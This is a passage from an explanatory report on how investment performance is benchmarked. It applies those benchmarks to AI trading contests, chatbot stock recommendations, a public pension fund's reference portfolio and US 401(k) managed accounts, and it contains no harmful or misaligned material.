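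Such disagreements arise partly because the methods treat funds that move together differently. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2016) tested British share funds with the method of Kosowski and colleagues and with the one that keeps the funds' joint movements. Before fees, 5 percent of managers did better than luck would explain under the first method, and none did under the second. After fees, the average manager failed to outperform under either.

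### Trading contests between AI models

Nof1's contest, Alpha Arena, is the best-known attempt to find out which AI models can trade. In the first round, held over 17 days in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 of real money and the same instructions, and traded cryptocurrency derivatives without human help. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest, gives each model's return, and ForkLog gives closing balances from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

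| Model | Return in Sina | Return from ForkLog's balances |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

The reports agree on the two winners but not on who came fourth. They give end dates a day apart, so they may use balances from different times. When trading with borrowed money in a volatile market, results can change a lot in a few hours.

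Seventeen days is about 0.047 years, whose square root is 0.22, so an agent would need an annual information ratio of about 9 to expect a t-statistic of 2 from the contest. The investing agent with a real edge of 2 percent a year has a ratio of one third, so the contest had almost no chance of revealing skill of that size.

*Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) tested for luck by comparing AI models with simulated traders that bought and sold the same assets at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. Partway through, DeepSeek and Qwen had more than doubled their money, but random trading did as well as the best model about 10 percent of the time. That figure seems to apply to a single random trader. If so, the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do as well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. The market then turned, most of the gains disappeared, and none of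 the final results looked better than random trading.

In the second round, eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares in four parallel contests, each lasting two weeks. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Azhang announced that the winner, Grok 4.20, had made money in all four contests and gained 12 percent on average.

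A profit in all four contests seems more impressive than Qwen's win. If the six profits had fallen at random among the 32 results, the chance that any one model would have four of them would be about 1 in 300. But the contests covered the same two weeks and the same few shares, so a trading habit that suited those weeks could have produced all four profits, which makes them closer to one result than to four.

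Longer or repeated contests would help, but those run so far have been short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 models on live markets for 50 trading days, and over that period an agent would need an information ratio of about 4.5 to have an expected t of 2. In a live currency-trading experiment described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, Qwen came first again with a gain of 9.9 percent, while DeepSeek, second in Alpha Arena's first round, lost 15.1 percent. Qwen's second win is mildly encouraging, but in a small field the same model will often win twice by chance.

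Business Standard reports that the blog Flat Circle compared 11 contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model was profitable in only two. Models with no skill would produce roughly this pattern if they paid trading costs and differed mainly in luck. The results don't prove that no model has skill, but they do mean that a provider can nearly always find a contest winner to advertise.

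Researchers could collect more results by replaying past markets, but a model may remember what happened in them. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a test with safeguards against this, such as showing each headline only after the minute it was published. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the computer's random numbers ended 5.2 points apart on average. If the results follow a bell curve, detecting a true difference of 2 points between two models would take about 80 runs of each, even in a single market period, and a user's own account gets only one run.

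Conduct is much easier to measure than returns. In Alpha Arena's first round, Qwen made 43 trades and Gemini 238, according to Sina, and in one contest of the second round Grok made 158 and Qwen 1,418. Every trade costs money, so a user can learn something useful from these numbers even when the returns are uninformative. Wang added a rule about holding cash to the instructions of a GPT-based agent. In all six pairs of runs, the agent held less in shares with the rule than without it, by 30.3 percentage points on average. Six pairs were enough to show that the agent followed the rule, but they could not have shown whether following it made money.

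## How investment results are measured, with and without a benchmark

A portfolio's excess return depends on which benchmark is subtracted from its return. Since the 1960s economists have proposed several benchmarks for mutual funds, each meant to remove gains that an investor could have had without a skilled manager. These benchmarks can give very different results for the same portfolio. If a trading agent's portfolio returned 12 percent in a year when the share market returned 10 percent and a safe deposit paid 4 percent, its excess return would be 2 percentage points over the market and 8 over the deposit.

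### From a plain index to Jensen's alpha

The simplest measure is the agent's return minus the return of a market index, here 12 − 10 = 2 points. Anyone can look up both numbers, but the agent may have earned the extra 2 points by taking more risk than the index carries.

Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. This one has a beta of 1.3, so when the market gains or loses 10 points relative to the deposit, the portfolio tends to gain or lose 13. An investor can get the same beta without any skill by borrowing money and investing it, along with her own, in an index fund. She will then beat the index in any year when shares return more than the interest rate on her loan.

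Jensen (1968) wanted to measure a fund manager's forecasting ability in a way that took account of risk. His measure is alpha:

alpha = portfolio return − [risk-free rate + beta × (market return − risk-free rate)]

The part in brackets is the return that a mix of an index fund and a deposit (or loan) with the same beta would have earned. Here that is 4 + 1.3 × (10 − 4) = 11.8 percent, so alpha is 0.2. The other 1.8 points of the agent's lead came from taking extra risk.

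Analysts must estimate beta, usually by fitting a line to the portfolio's monthly returns and the market's, after subtracting the risk-free rate from both. The slope of the line is beta and its intercept is alpha. A small error in beta matters, because if the true beta were 1.4 rather than 1.3, alpha would be −0.4.

Alpha can also be misleading when a manager is good at predicting the whole market. *Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Grinblatt and Titman, 1989) lists this among the standard criticisms. Suppose the market beats the deposit by 12 points in half of all years and matches it in the rest, and a manager always knows which kind of year is coming. In good years he borrows enough to have a beta of 2 and earns 24 points more than the deposit. In the other years he holds only the deposit. He averages 12 points above the deposit, twice as much as the market, with an average beta of 1.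 But the line through his results has a slope of 2 and an intercept of zero, so his alpha is zero. An AI agent that moves in and out of shares overnight could be misjudged in the same way.

### Benchmarks that resemble the portfolio

In 1992 the economist William Sharpe proposed style analysis, which replaces the single market index with a mixture of indexes, for example of large companies, small companies, technology shares and bonds. A computer finds the mixture whose past returns tracked the portfolio's most closely. No weight may be negative and the weights must add up to 100 percent, so the mixture is one that an ordinary investor could have bought. What remains is the selection return:

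selection return = portfolio return − sum of (weight of each index × its return)

Suppose the agent's returns moved like an even mixture of the market index and a technology-heavy portfolio that earned 14 percent. The mixture earned 12 percent, so the agent's selection return is zero.

Style analysis needs only returns, so it can be used when a provider won't say what it holds. It works badly if none of the indexes resembles the agent's investments, or if the agent keeps changing its style. An agent that held chip makers in spring and gold miners in autumn would be compared with a blend that it never held. Style analysis also gives an agent no credit for choosing technology shares because it correctly expected them to do well, which is arguably a skill.

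A more exact comparison is possible for anyone who knows the holdings. Daniel, Grinblatt, Titman and Wermers published one in 1997, and researchers call it DGTW after them. Ferson and Wang (2020), in *A Panel Regression Approach to Holdings-based Fund Performance Measures*, describe the steps. First one sorts all shares into five equal groups by company size. Each of these is split into five by how the company's market value compares with its value in the accounts, and each of the resulting 25 into five by the shares' returns over roughly the past year. That makes 125 groups. Every share in the portfolio then has its own benchmark, the average return of the group it most resembles, with larger companies counting for more:

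DGTW = sum of (weight of each share × (its return − its group's return))

| Part of the agent's portfolio | Weight | Return | Matching groups | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, expensive shares that had risen | 60% | 16% | 17% | −0.6 |
| Other shares | 40% | 6% | 5% | +0.4 |
| Whole portfolio | 100% | 12% | 12.2% | −0.2 |

The sorting by past returns matters because shares that have done well over the past year have tended to keep doing well for a while, an effect called momentum. A manager who only buys last year's winners can therefore look skilled. *Fund Performance*, Sewell's bibliography of the field, quotes Mark Carhart's 1997 finding that common factors in share returns and funds' expenses almost completely explain why some funds keep doing well. The exception was the worst funds, whose continued poor performance he could not explain.

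DGTW does not account for industry, so two shares can match on size, price and momentum and still belong to different industries. It also uses the returns of the shares themselves, so it leaves out the trading costs and fees that investors pay.

### Portfolios that AI models recommend

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) applied DGTW to the shares that chatbots recommend. Since August 2025 they have collected daily recommendations from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using requests that a household might type. One request was for a portfolio to beat a market index over a year, and another was to manage an existing portfolio. The models couldn't have remembered the returns, which came after the recommendations.

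According to Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the study, the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.748 percent over six months, a statistically significant difference. But they beat shares of similar size, price and momentum by only 0.644 percent, which was not statistically significant.

The holdings explain much of the difference. ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 stocks and put 18 to 20 percent of the money in the chip maker Nvidia. Gemini's typical portfolio had four or five stocks. Chip companies made up 41 percent of the AI portfolios on average, compared with 21 percent of the S&P 500, according to *AI選股致命傷！美NBER研究示警*, a Chinese-language news report by 余. The recommended companies also appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average listed firm, and Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention is the main driver of the recommendations.

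When the request set no limit on beta, the average was 1.6. A portfolio with that beta would gain the whole 1.748 percent without any skill if the market beat the risk-free rate by about 2.9 points over the six months. From January 2026, one request specified a beta between 0.9 and 1.1, and the models kept choosing portfolios near the top of that range.

This is good evidence of what these models buy, but it does little to show whether they can pick shares. The 0.644 percent would be worth having if it lasted, but six months is far too short to tell it from luck. The record for Claude, Gemini and Grok covers only about four weeks. Trading costs would reduce any gain, since the actively managed portfolios replaced between 3 and 9 percent of their holdings every day. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) adds that the study is about untrained investors,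 and that a professional might get better answers by asking more precise questions.

A test in China shows an even larger gap between two ways of measuring results. In *AI cannot pick stocks*, Klement describes how a Tsinghua University team had ten models trade Chinese shares on past data from the start of 2024 to April 2026, with identifying details removed so that the models couldn't recognise the companies. Five models beat the CSI 300 index, and Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 85.3 percent against the index's 36.9. The researchers then removed the returns that came from each portfolio's style and its exposure to common factors. Only Claude Opus 4.7 still had a positive stock-picking alpha, of 0.2 percent, and Qwen's was negative.

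*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that four AI platforms beat the market by an average of 3.04 percent a month when the prompts told them to reason step by step. With less detailed instructions, the gains of ChatGPT and DeepSeek were not statistically significant. These gains are measured against a market benchmark, so some of them could come from the same tendency to pick risky, fashionable shares that Carlin and colleagues found.

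That explanation fits *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) less well. An AI system scored large American companies every day, and the 20 highest-scoring stocks earned an abnormal return of about 46 percent a year after adjustment for standard risk factors. Their beta was only 0.298, so market risk can't account for the result. But an edge that large in heavily traded shares should attract imitators quickly, and it would be surprising if it lasted. On balance, the studies that adjust for style give users little reason to think that a general-purpose chatbot picks better shares than a cheap fund with similar holdings.

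### Why the choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking

A fifth way to judge the trading agent from the start of this section is to compare it directly with the technology-heavy portfolio.

| Yardstick | What it needs besides the portfolio's return | Benchmark's return | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | The index's return | 10.0% | +2.0 |
| Jensen's alpha | Beta and the risk-free rate | 11.8% | +0.2 |
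| Style analysis | A run of returns and several indexes | 12.0% | 0.0 |
| DGTW | All holdings | 12.2% | −0.2 |
| Technology-heavy portfolio | Agreement that it is the right comparison | 14.0% | −2.0 |

Roll argued in 1978, in *Ambiguity when Performance is Measured by the Securities Market Line*, that even a proper adjustment for risk would not settle which investors are better. He imagined a contest much like today's trading contests between AI models. Each contestant picks a portfolio, the judges observe returns over several periods, and they declare the consistent winners superior. To allow for risk, the judges draw the securities market line, which gives the return a portfolio should have earned for its beta. A portfolio's alpha is its distance above or below that line.

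The line depends on the index. Economists call an index efficient if no other portfolio with the same average return fluctuated less. If the judges use an efficient index, it follows mathematically that every portfolio lies exactly on the line, so every alpha is zero and nobody wins. The judges can find winners and losers only by using an inefficient index. There are many inefficient indexes, and using different ones can produce different rankings of the same contestants.

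We can see how this happens by comparing the agent with a more cautious one that earned 9 percent, first using the market as the index and then using the technology-heavy portfolio.

| | First agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 12% | 9% |
| Beta against the market | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Alpha against the market | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta against the technology-heavy portfolio | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Alpha against the technology-heavy portfolio | −1.0 | +0.5 |

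The first agent is better by one index and worse by the other, even though both calculations allow for risk. Most indexes rise and fall together, but that doesn't help much. In an earlier paper, *Critique of asset pricing theory tests*, Roll (1977) warned that the high correlation between indexes makes their exact composition seem unimportant, even though different compositions can lead to quite different conclusions.

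Mayers and Rice defended the securities market line. Roll (1979), in *A reply to Mayers and Rice (1979)*, answered that they had not removed the ambiguity, because whoever judged the results still had to choose an index. He thought, however, that such comparisons should be about right for estimating how a specific event affected returns.

Dybvig and Ross (1985) showed in *The Analytics of Performance Measurement Using a Security Market Line* that the method still has some use. They confirmed that good and bad portfolios can both appear above or below the line when the index is inefficient. But if the line starts from the return on a riskless asset that people can buy, an efficient portfolio must lie above it, so a negative alpha is a sign that the portfolio could be improved. A positive alpha proves little, since very inefficient portfolios can lie above the line too. Their companion paper,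 *Differential Information and Performance Measurement Using a Security Market Line*, adds that a manager who knows more than the market can also appear above or below the line.

Roll's argument is a bigger problem for claims about skill than for a user's own decisions. Whether an agent counts as skilled may depend on the index chosen, but the user can still determine whether it did better than the fund they would otherwise have bought. The user should not let the provider choose the comparison after the results are in, because a provider with five measures to choose from can usually find one on which its agent did well.

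### A public fund that publishes its own yardstick

The New Zealand Superannuation Fund chooses its benchmark in advance. The state set up the fund to help pay for future pensions, and a public body called the Guardians manages it. NZ Super Fund's *Reference portfolio* describes the benchmark that the Guardians' board has set since 2010, a notional portfolio of low-cost, passive, listed investments that would suit the fund's aims and risk tolerance. It holds 80 percent in shares and 20 percent in bonds, with foreign currency fully hedged to the New Zealand dollar. In the September 2023 breakdown, global shares made up 75 percent of the portfolio and New Zealand shares 5 percent.

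The Guardians could just hold the reference portfolio. Any departure from it is an active decision, and the difference between the fund's return and the portfolio's, after costs, shows whether those decisions improved the fund's return. In the year to June 2026 the fund returned 14.17 percent, 0.10 percent less than the reference portfolio, according to Guardians of NZ Super (2026). The year before, it returned 0.98 percent more than the portfolio.

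Portfolio.hu's *Figyelmeztetést küldött a piacoknak a világ legsikeresebb állami alapja* (2026) reports that the fund held fewer American shares than its reference portfolio in a year when the S&P 500 rose by more than 20 percent. That decision probably explains the shortfall. The fund's chief executive, Jo Townsend, expects American returns to fall back towards their long-run average. She may be right, but one year is too short to tell. The Guardians judge themselves over 20 years and expect to add 0.9 percent a year, a target they lowered from 1.0 percent in July 2026, according to NZ Super Fund's *Passive benchmark*.

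A fund's total lead since it started can mislead, because it can grow even in a year when the fund trails its benchmark. The Guardians say that the fund has earned NZ$22.59 billion more than a passive investor with the same appetite for risk would have. The figure was NZ$19.84 billion in NZ Super Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), so the lead grew by almost 3 billion in a year when the fund trailed. This is probably due to compounding, since a lead of 19.84 billion that earns the reference portfolio's 14.27 percent becomes 22.67 billion. The year's shortfall of 0.10 percent, on a fund of about 85 billion, cost less than 0.1 billion.

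The fund also compares its return with the interest on 90-day government debt, which was 2.71 percent in the latest year according to News Wire's *NZ Super Fund hits $94.4b and outpays the Crown* (2026). This comes close to comparing the fund with what the government would have done without it, because the government could have borrowed less. The fund's return was more than 11 percentage points higher. The state therefore did very well by investing that year, although the managers' active decisions added nothing.

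The main weakness is that the board sets the standard for judging its own organisation. A less risky reference portfolio would be easier to beat when shares are rising. The Guardians review the portfolio every five years, and in 2015 they dropped a 5 percent holding in property. This year's review kept the 80/20 split. Publishing the contents at least lets outsiders see such changes.

Canada's federal government sets a reference portfolio for PSP, which manages public-sector pensions. Pension Pulse's *A Discussion With PSP Investments' CEO on Their Fiscal Year 2026 Results* (2026) quotes a newspaper report that PSP earned 6.5 percent in its latest financial year, compared with 11.7 percent for the government's portfolio and a still higher 13.1 percent for PSP's own internal benchmark.

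An investor could do the same on a small scale. Before giving a trading agent access to her account, she could write down the alternative she will compare it with, such as 80 percent in a global share fund and 20 percent in a bond fund. The comparison is fair only if the agent takes about as much risk as that mix. A single alternative is also harder to choose when an account is tailored to one person's age and other savings.

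### Comparing a manager with his own earlier portfolio

Grinblatt and Titman (1993), in *Performance Measurement without Benchmarks*, found a way to avoid choosing an index. They compared what a manager holds now with what he held earlier. For each asset, one takes the change in its weight and multiplies it by the return that followed:

measure = sum of (weight now − earlier weight) × return in the next period

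One then averages the result over all periods. Suppose a manager moves from 50 percent in each of two shares to 70 percent in one and 30 percent in the other, and the larger holding then returns 5 percent and the smaller one 1 percent. The measure is 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 percent, which is the difference between the 3.8 percent the new portfolio earned and the 3.0 percent the old one would have earned. If both shares had returned 10 percentage points more, the measure would still be 0.8 percent, because the changes in weight add up to zero and a general rise in prices cancels out.

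A manager without special information can't tell which shares are about to do better, so changes to his portfolio should be unrelated to the returns that follow. A manager with such information will tend to buy shares before they rise. A manager's earlier portfolio weights serve as an estimate of what he would normally hold.

This works only if the assets' expected returns don't change along with the weights and the new portfolio isn't riskier than the old one. Suppose shares return 8 percent on average and a deposit pays 3 percent. Someone who moves from 50 to 70 percent in shares, with the rest in the deposit, can expect a score of 0.2 × 8 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 percent without knowing anything. A trading agent that starts with cash and buys shares in a rising market would get a higher score than it deserves for the same reason.

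If the gap between the two dates is too short, the earlier portfolio may already reflect what the manager knew, which hides part of the manager's skill. If the gap is too long, the portfolio's risk may have changed. Ferson and Wang follow Grinblatt and Titman's criteria and use a gap of one year.

Grinblatt and Titman applied the measure to a large sample of American mutual funds between 1976 and 1985. The managers' choices earned significantly positive returns after allowing for risk, especially in aggressive growth funds, which buy shares in fast-growing companies. Investors didn't necessarily gain. Ferson and Wang point out that such measures use hypothetical returns before costs, where evidence of skill is easier to find than in the returns investors receive. Fama and French also found some good managers before expenses.

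Momentum may account for part of the result. If one of two equally weighted shares rises by 50 percent and the other stays flat, the weights become 60 and 40 percent without any trade. If shares that have recently done well continue to do so, a manager who has made no trades gets a positive score. A later version by Ferson and Khang deals with this by comparing the current weights with those the earlier portfolio would have reached without trading. It also removes the part of the returns that public information could have predicted.

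The measure misses a kind of skill that users may care about more. A manager who bought excellent shares ten years ago and has kept their weights constant scores zero. Ferson and Wang split a fund's performance into the parts due to its average holdings and to well-timed changes. Grinblatt and Titman's measure mostly captures the timing, while DGTW mostly captures the average holdings. The average holdings predicted a fund's later performance better, so someone choosing a manager would lose useful information by relying only on the measure without a benchmark.

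The measure also requires a full record of holdings. Researchers usually have only monthly or quarterly snapshots of mutual funds, which miss any share that a manager buys and sells in between. For an AI agent that made 1,418 trades in two weeks, as Qwen did in one contest, such snapshots would be almost useless. But a broker has the time and price of every trade in a customer's account, so it could calculate the measure for a trading agent more exactly than Grinblatt and Titman could for a fund. The user would still need a long record to rule out luck.

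### Whether a log of options could do the same

An agent that shops or compares insurance has no portfolio weights, but it could log the options it found and the one it chose. The user could then compare the agent's choice with the options it rejected. This is an extrapolation from research on shares, and the method works less well here than it does for shares.

The agent that renewed a home insurance policy for £620 might have logged quotes of £620, £650, £700 and £710 for the same cover. Their average is £670, so the agent's choice was £50 cheaper than a random pick would be on average. But if a £560 quote was available elsewhere and the agent never found it, the log would not include it. The log is therefore evidence of how well the agent chose among the quotes it found, but not of how well it searched. In most of Dentsu's tests, Muse considered only one brand, so there was no other brand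 to compare its choice with.

Share prices also continue to be published whether or not anyone bought the shares, so a researcher can work out what the rejected ones would have earned. With running shoes, nobody learns whether the rejected pairs would have fitted better. The provider's software writes the log, so it could include a few bad options to make the chosen one look good.

The closest real example comes from an American investment adviser that uses AI. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* summarises a May 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman, who obtained the adviser's complete records of 3,141 conversations between February and June 2024. The AI recommended 4,535 portfolios, and customers invested in about 10 percent of them. Because the records included the portfolios customers didn't invest in, the researchers could check how those would have performed.

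The chosen portfolios did worse than the ignored ones on the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's return above the risk-free rate by how much its returns vary. They were riskier without earning more. In longer conversations, the last portfolio the AI recommended also did worse than the first, apparently because customers had steered it towards holding fewer shares and ones that had recently done well. Over two quarters, each extra message from the customer was associated with a 2.1 percent lower Sharpe ratio.

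The study doesn't prove that the messages caused the damage, since people who wanted risky portfolios may have written more. But the log made it possible to separate the AI's suggestions from the customers' choices. A customer who saw only her final return could easily have blamed the AI for risk she had added herself.

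## Managed retirement accounts and automated advisers

Since about 1990, some American workers have been able to hand their retirement savings to something like a personal trading agent. In a 401(k) plan, the main workplace retirement account in the US, employees decide how much of their pay to save and how to divide it among a menu of funds. An employee with a managed account has a provider choose the funds to suit her and adjust the mix over the years. Because each account is tailored, there is no obvious index to compare it with.

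*401(K) Plans* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, covers eight providers that together had over 95 percent of the managed account market. These accounts held more than $100 billion at the time. The report concludes that managed accounts can be useful, but that most of the people paying for one lacked the figures to tell whether it was worth the fee.

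### One worker, seven providers

The provider gets basic facts such as age, pay, balance and savings rate from the company that keeps the plan's records. Six of the eight providers would also consider personal details, such as a worker's tolerance for risk or a spouse's savings. Generally fewer than a third of customers supplied any, and at some providers fewer than 15 percent did. People in the industry told GAO that customers who never supply personal details may end up with much the same investments as they would in a target-date fund, which doesn't charge the extra fee. Target-date funds hold mostly shares when retirement is far off and move into bonds as it approaches.

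Most providers used formal methods to find the mix of funds with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. One provider normally just subtracted the worker's age from 100 and put that percentage in shares.

To see how much this mattered, GAO invented a plan with 14 funds and three workers, and asked the providers how they would invest for each worker. Seven replied. For a 30-year-old woman with $10,000 saved and a salary of $36,000, they would put between 48 and 87 percent of the money in stocks. The 48 percent figure probably comes from the defensive version of a portfolio that its provider moves between stocks and cash. Without it, the lowest figure is 52 percent. If stocks fell by 30 percent and her other investments held their value, she would lose 16 percent with the most cautious remaining provider and 26 percent with the least cautious. She couldn't tell from either loss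 whether her provider had made a mistake.

GAO also tested whether personal details changed the investments that providers chose. It told them that a 57-year-old man would receive a pension of $11,000 a year, that his wife had her own savings, and that he had the lowest possible tolerance for risk. Four of the seven providers changed his investments. Two of the other three had told GAO that they never use such information.

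One provider charged a flat $20 a year. The others charged between 0.08 and 1 percent of the balance, so a worker with $500,000 could pay from $20 to $5,000 a year. GAO saw little sign that providers that personalised more charged more. It calculated that someone who starts with $17,000 and earns $40,000 a year would pay about $12,800 over 20 years at the highest rate and $1,100 at 0.08 percent.

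### What participants and employers were told

The Labor Department makes employers show the one-, five- and ten-year returns of every ordinary fund on a 401(k) menu beside those of a broad market index. Employers generally had to give only the provider's name and the fees for a managed account. The department regards most managed accounts as a service rather than an investment, so the rule on returns doesn't apply to them.

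GAO looked at statements three providers sent to participants. All three providers forecast the participant's retirement income, but only one gave the account's past performance and fees. A forecast is a poor substitute for past results, because the provider chooses the assumptions and nobody will know for decades whether the forecast was right.

Some providers told GAO that they couldn't easily benchmark such personal accounts. One, which builds 20 to 50 portfolios for each plan, thought there was no way to measure performance at all. But a smaller firm, R.T. Jones, was already benchmarking its accounts. For a customer with 80 percent shares and 20 percent bonds, it made a reference portfolio by blending a share index and a bond index in the same proportions, then showed how far the customer's portfolio had finished above or below the blend after fees. R.T. Jones had only five levels of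 risk to match, which made benchmarking easier, but GAO also found a statement with performance figures from a provider that tailored accounts individually.

The law makes the employer responsible for choosing and monitoring the provider. GAO interviewed ten employers that offered managed accounts. Nine had considered fees when they chose a provider, and one, whose provider charged employees nothing extra, had considered investment performance. Six had accepted the provider that their record keeper offered without looking at any other. One provider estimated that an employer that wanted to switch might have to spend $400,000 and wait more than a year to connect a new provider to the record keeper's system.

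An employer that did want to compare providers would have struggled because they didn't all report the same measures. A few reported returns, while others reported changes in risk, savings rates or how ready employees were to retire.

GAO also ran an online survey of participants for almost seven months, but nobody completed it. The link may have reached too few people, though the result fits with how few customers told their provider anything about themselves.

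### Six recommendations, twelve years later

GAO made six recommendations to the Labor Department. The status column comes from GAO's tracking page, where the latest updates on the open recommendations are from April 2026.

| What GAO asked the department to do | Status |
|---|---|
| Review conflicts of interest in services offered near retirement | Closed as implemented |
| Consider the legal duties of providers that employees opt to use | Closed as implemented |
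| Give employers guidance on choosing and overseeing providers | Open |
| Make employers request more than one provider to choose from | Open |
| Require standard performance and benchmark figures for participants | Open |
| Require standard performance and benchmark figures for employers | Open |

GAO suggested that participants could see the combined returns of a plan's managed accounts beside those of market indexes and a suitable custom benchmark. Providers could give employers the returns of typical cautious, moderate and aggressive portfolios, as well as the actual return of each employee's account.

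The department agreed in 2014 to consider both ideas in two rule-making projects. In 2017 it dropped one project and moved the other to its long-term list. It later said it would look at the responses to two public requests for information, but by August 2025 it had decided the responses were not enough to act on. It is now considering whether to gather more evidence about the figures for participants under a 2022 retirement law. It told GAO that its leadership was considering "whether and how" to respond on the figures for employers.

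The 2022 law requires the department to let plans use blended benchmarks for funds that mix shares and bonds. Such benchmarks would suit managed accounts well, but a rule about funds won't cover them while the department classifies most of them as services. Even the closed recommendations achieved less than they appear to in the table. GAO closed the one on conflicts of interest because of a 2016 rule, but a federal appeals court struck that rule down in 2018.

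### Four yardsticks for a tailored account

Suppose a 57-year-old's managed account is 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. Over a year shares return 12 percent and bonds 2 percent, and her account returns 7.4 percent after fees. Before she enrolled, she held 30 percent in shares. She could compare the account with at least four things.

| Yardstick | Its return | Her account | What the comparison leaves out |
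|---|---|---|---|
| Target-date fund with 45% in shares | 6.5% | +0.9 | Whether that fund's risk resembles hers |
| Blend of indexes, 60% shares | 8.0% | −0.6 | Whether 60% in shares was right for her |
| Similar clients of the same provider | 7.3% | +0.1 | Any mistake the provider makes for everyone |
| Her holdings before she enrolled | 5.0% | +2.4 | Changes she would have made herself |

A target-date fund is probably the most natural comparison, since many employees would otherwise hold one. But companies disagree about how much risk such a fund should take, and GAO's *401(k) Retirement Plans* (2024) found that the funds' investments varied more within ten years of the target date. When markets fell between February and March 2020, the average fund for people retiring in 2020 lost 8 percent and the average fund for 2060 lost 14 percent, but returns varied more among funds close to their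 target dates. If another company's fund for her retirement year held 60 percent in shares, it would have returned about 8.0 percent, and her account would look worse instead of better.

The matched blend removes that problem and is the fairest test of the provider's choice of funds. However, it doesn't test whether the provider chose the right level of risk, which is much of what she pays for. A provider that ignored her husband's pension and put far too much of her money in shares could still match its blend every year.

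Comparing a client's account with those of similar clients at the same provider helps to catch errors in her account, such as a missed rebalancing, but not a bad method, because the provider uses the same method for all of them. Comparing her account with those of other providers' clients would be a better check on the method, but those accounts could carry very different levels of risk, as GAO's examples of hypothetical workers show.

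Comparing a saver's managed account with the holdings she had before she enrolled comes closest to measuring what enrolment did for her, provided that she would have left those holdings alone. The comparison can be badly misleading if she owned one risky share that happened to soar. A provider could easily calculate it, since the record keeper knows what she owned on the day she joined.

She learns more from comparing the account with both the matched blend and her old holdings than with either alone. The account beat her old holdings by 2.4 points. Moving from 30 to 60 percent in shares added 3.0 points (8.0 − 5.0), and the provider's choice of funds and its fees took away 0.6 (8.0 − 7.4). So her whole gain came from taking more risk in a good year for shares. That may well have been good advice for someone with years to go before retirement, but she should know that the same change would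 have lost her money in a bad year.

### The benefits that returns leave out

Providers argue that returns don't reflect the main benefits of their service, which are that people save more and spread their risks better. Some evidence supports the claim about saving. One provider told GAO that its customers contributed 1.9 percent of salary more than employees who managed their own accounts, and that 69 percent of its customers saved enough to get their employer's full matching contribution, compared with 62 percent of the others.

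An employer's match can be worth more than the fee. In GAO's hypothetical plan, the company adds 50 cents for each dollar an employee saves, up to 6 percent of pay. If an employee earning $40,000 raises her saving from 4 to 6 percent of pay, she puts in another $800 a year and the company adds another $400. Her fee, at 0.45 percent of a $60,000 balance, is $270. The extra match covers the fee even if the provider's investment decisions add nothing, but it won't appear in the account's rate of return. The $800 shouldn't count as a gain because it was already her money.

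It is less clear that higher savings are due to the managed account itself. People who are keen to save may be more likely to sign up for one. The provider also encourages its customers to save more, but an employer could do that by sending a letter. GAO also notes that some employees can get similar advice without a managed account.

One provider's study assessed diversification and classed 43 percent of the employees who invested for themselves as having an unsuitable amount in shares for their age. That standard isn't neutral, because providers differ by 35 percentage points on how much the same 30-year-old should hold in shares. GAO reproduces better evidence from the fund company Vanguard, which shows people's annual returns between 2007 and 2012 after the fee for managed accounts.

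| Position among investors | Managed account | Own choices | One target-date fund | One balanced fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (poor result) | 0.2% | −1.9% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Median | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 95th percentile (good result) | 3.6% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

Managed accounts narrowed the range of results. At the 5th percentile, people who chose their own investments lost 1.9 percent a year, while those with managed accounts gained slightly. A participant who looked only at her own return could not see this protection. But target-date funds and balanced funds, which keep a fixed mix of shares and bonds, protected people even better, without the extra fee.

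These figures cover one company's customers over a five-year period that included the 2008 crash, which favoured people with a lot of bonds. They also don't compare people of the same age. Another provider told GAO that its customers earned 1.82 percentage points a year more, after fees, than people without managed accounts. Both claims can be true, because they cover different customers and perhaps different years. Without standard reporting, an employer could not find out which was more typical.

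GAO's projection is weaker than the data behind it. GAO projected a balance after 20 years of about $143,000 at an annual return of 2.4 percent and about $108,000 at −0.1 percent. A quarter of Vanguard's managed accounts earned 2.4 percent or more a year in one five-year period, and a quarter earned −0.1 percent or less in a different one. But nothing suggests that someone who did badly in one period would keep doing so for 20 years.

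### Which clients gain from an automated adviser

Automated advisers, often called robo-advisers, use software to choose a portfolio for each client, usually for a lower fee than a human adviser would charge. Economists have compared portfolios before and after clients started using one, and the results depend heavily on how the clients invested before.

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) examines a tool that an Indian broker offered its customers. The tool calculated a better-diversified stock portfolio from a customer's existing holdings, and the customer could then place the suggested trades almost automatically. Customers who had held only a few stocks ended up with more, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Those who were already well diversified gained much less. They traded more, but their average performance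 did not clearly improve. In both groups, the tool reduced common mistakes such as selling winning stocks too early and holding on to losing ones.

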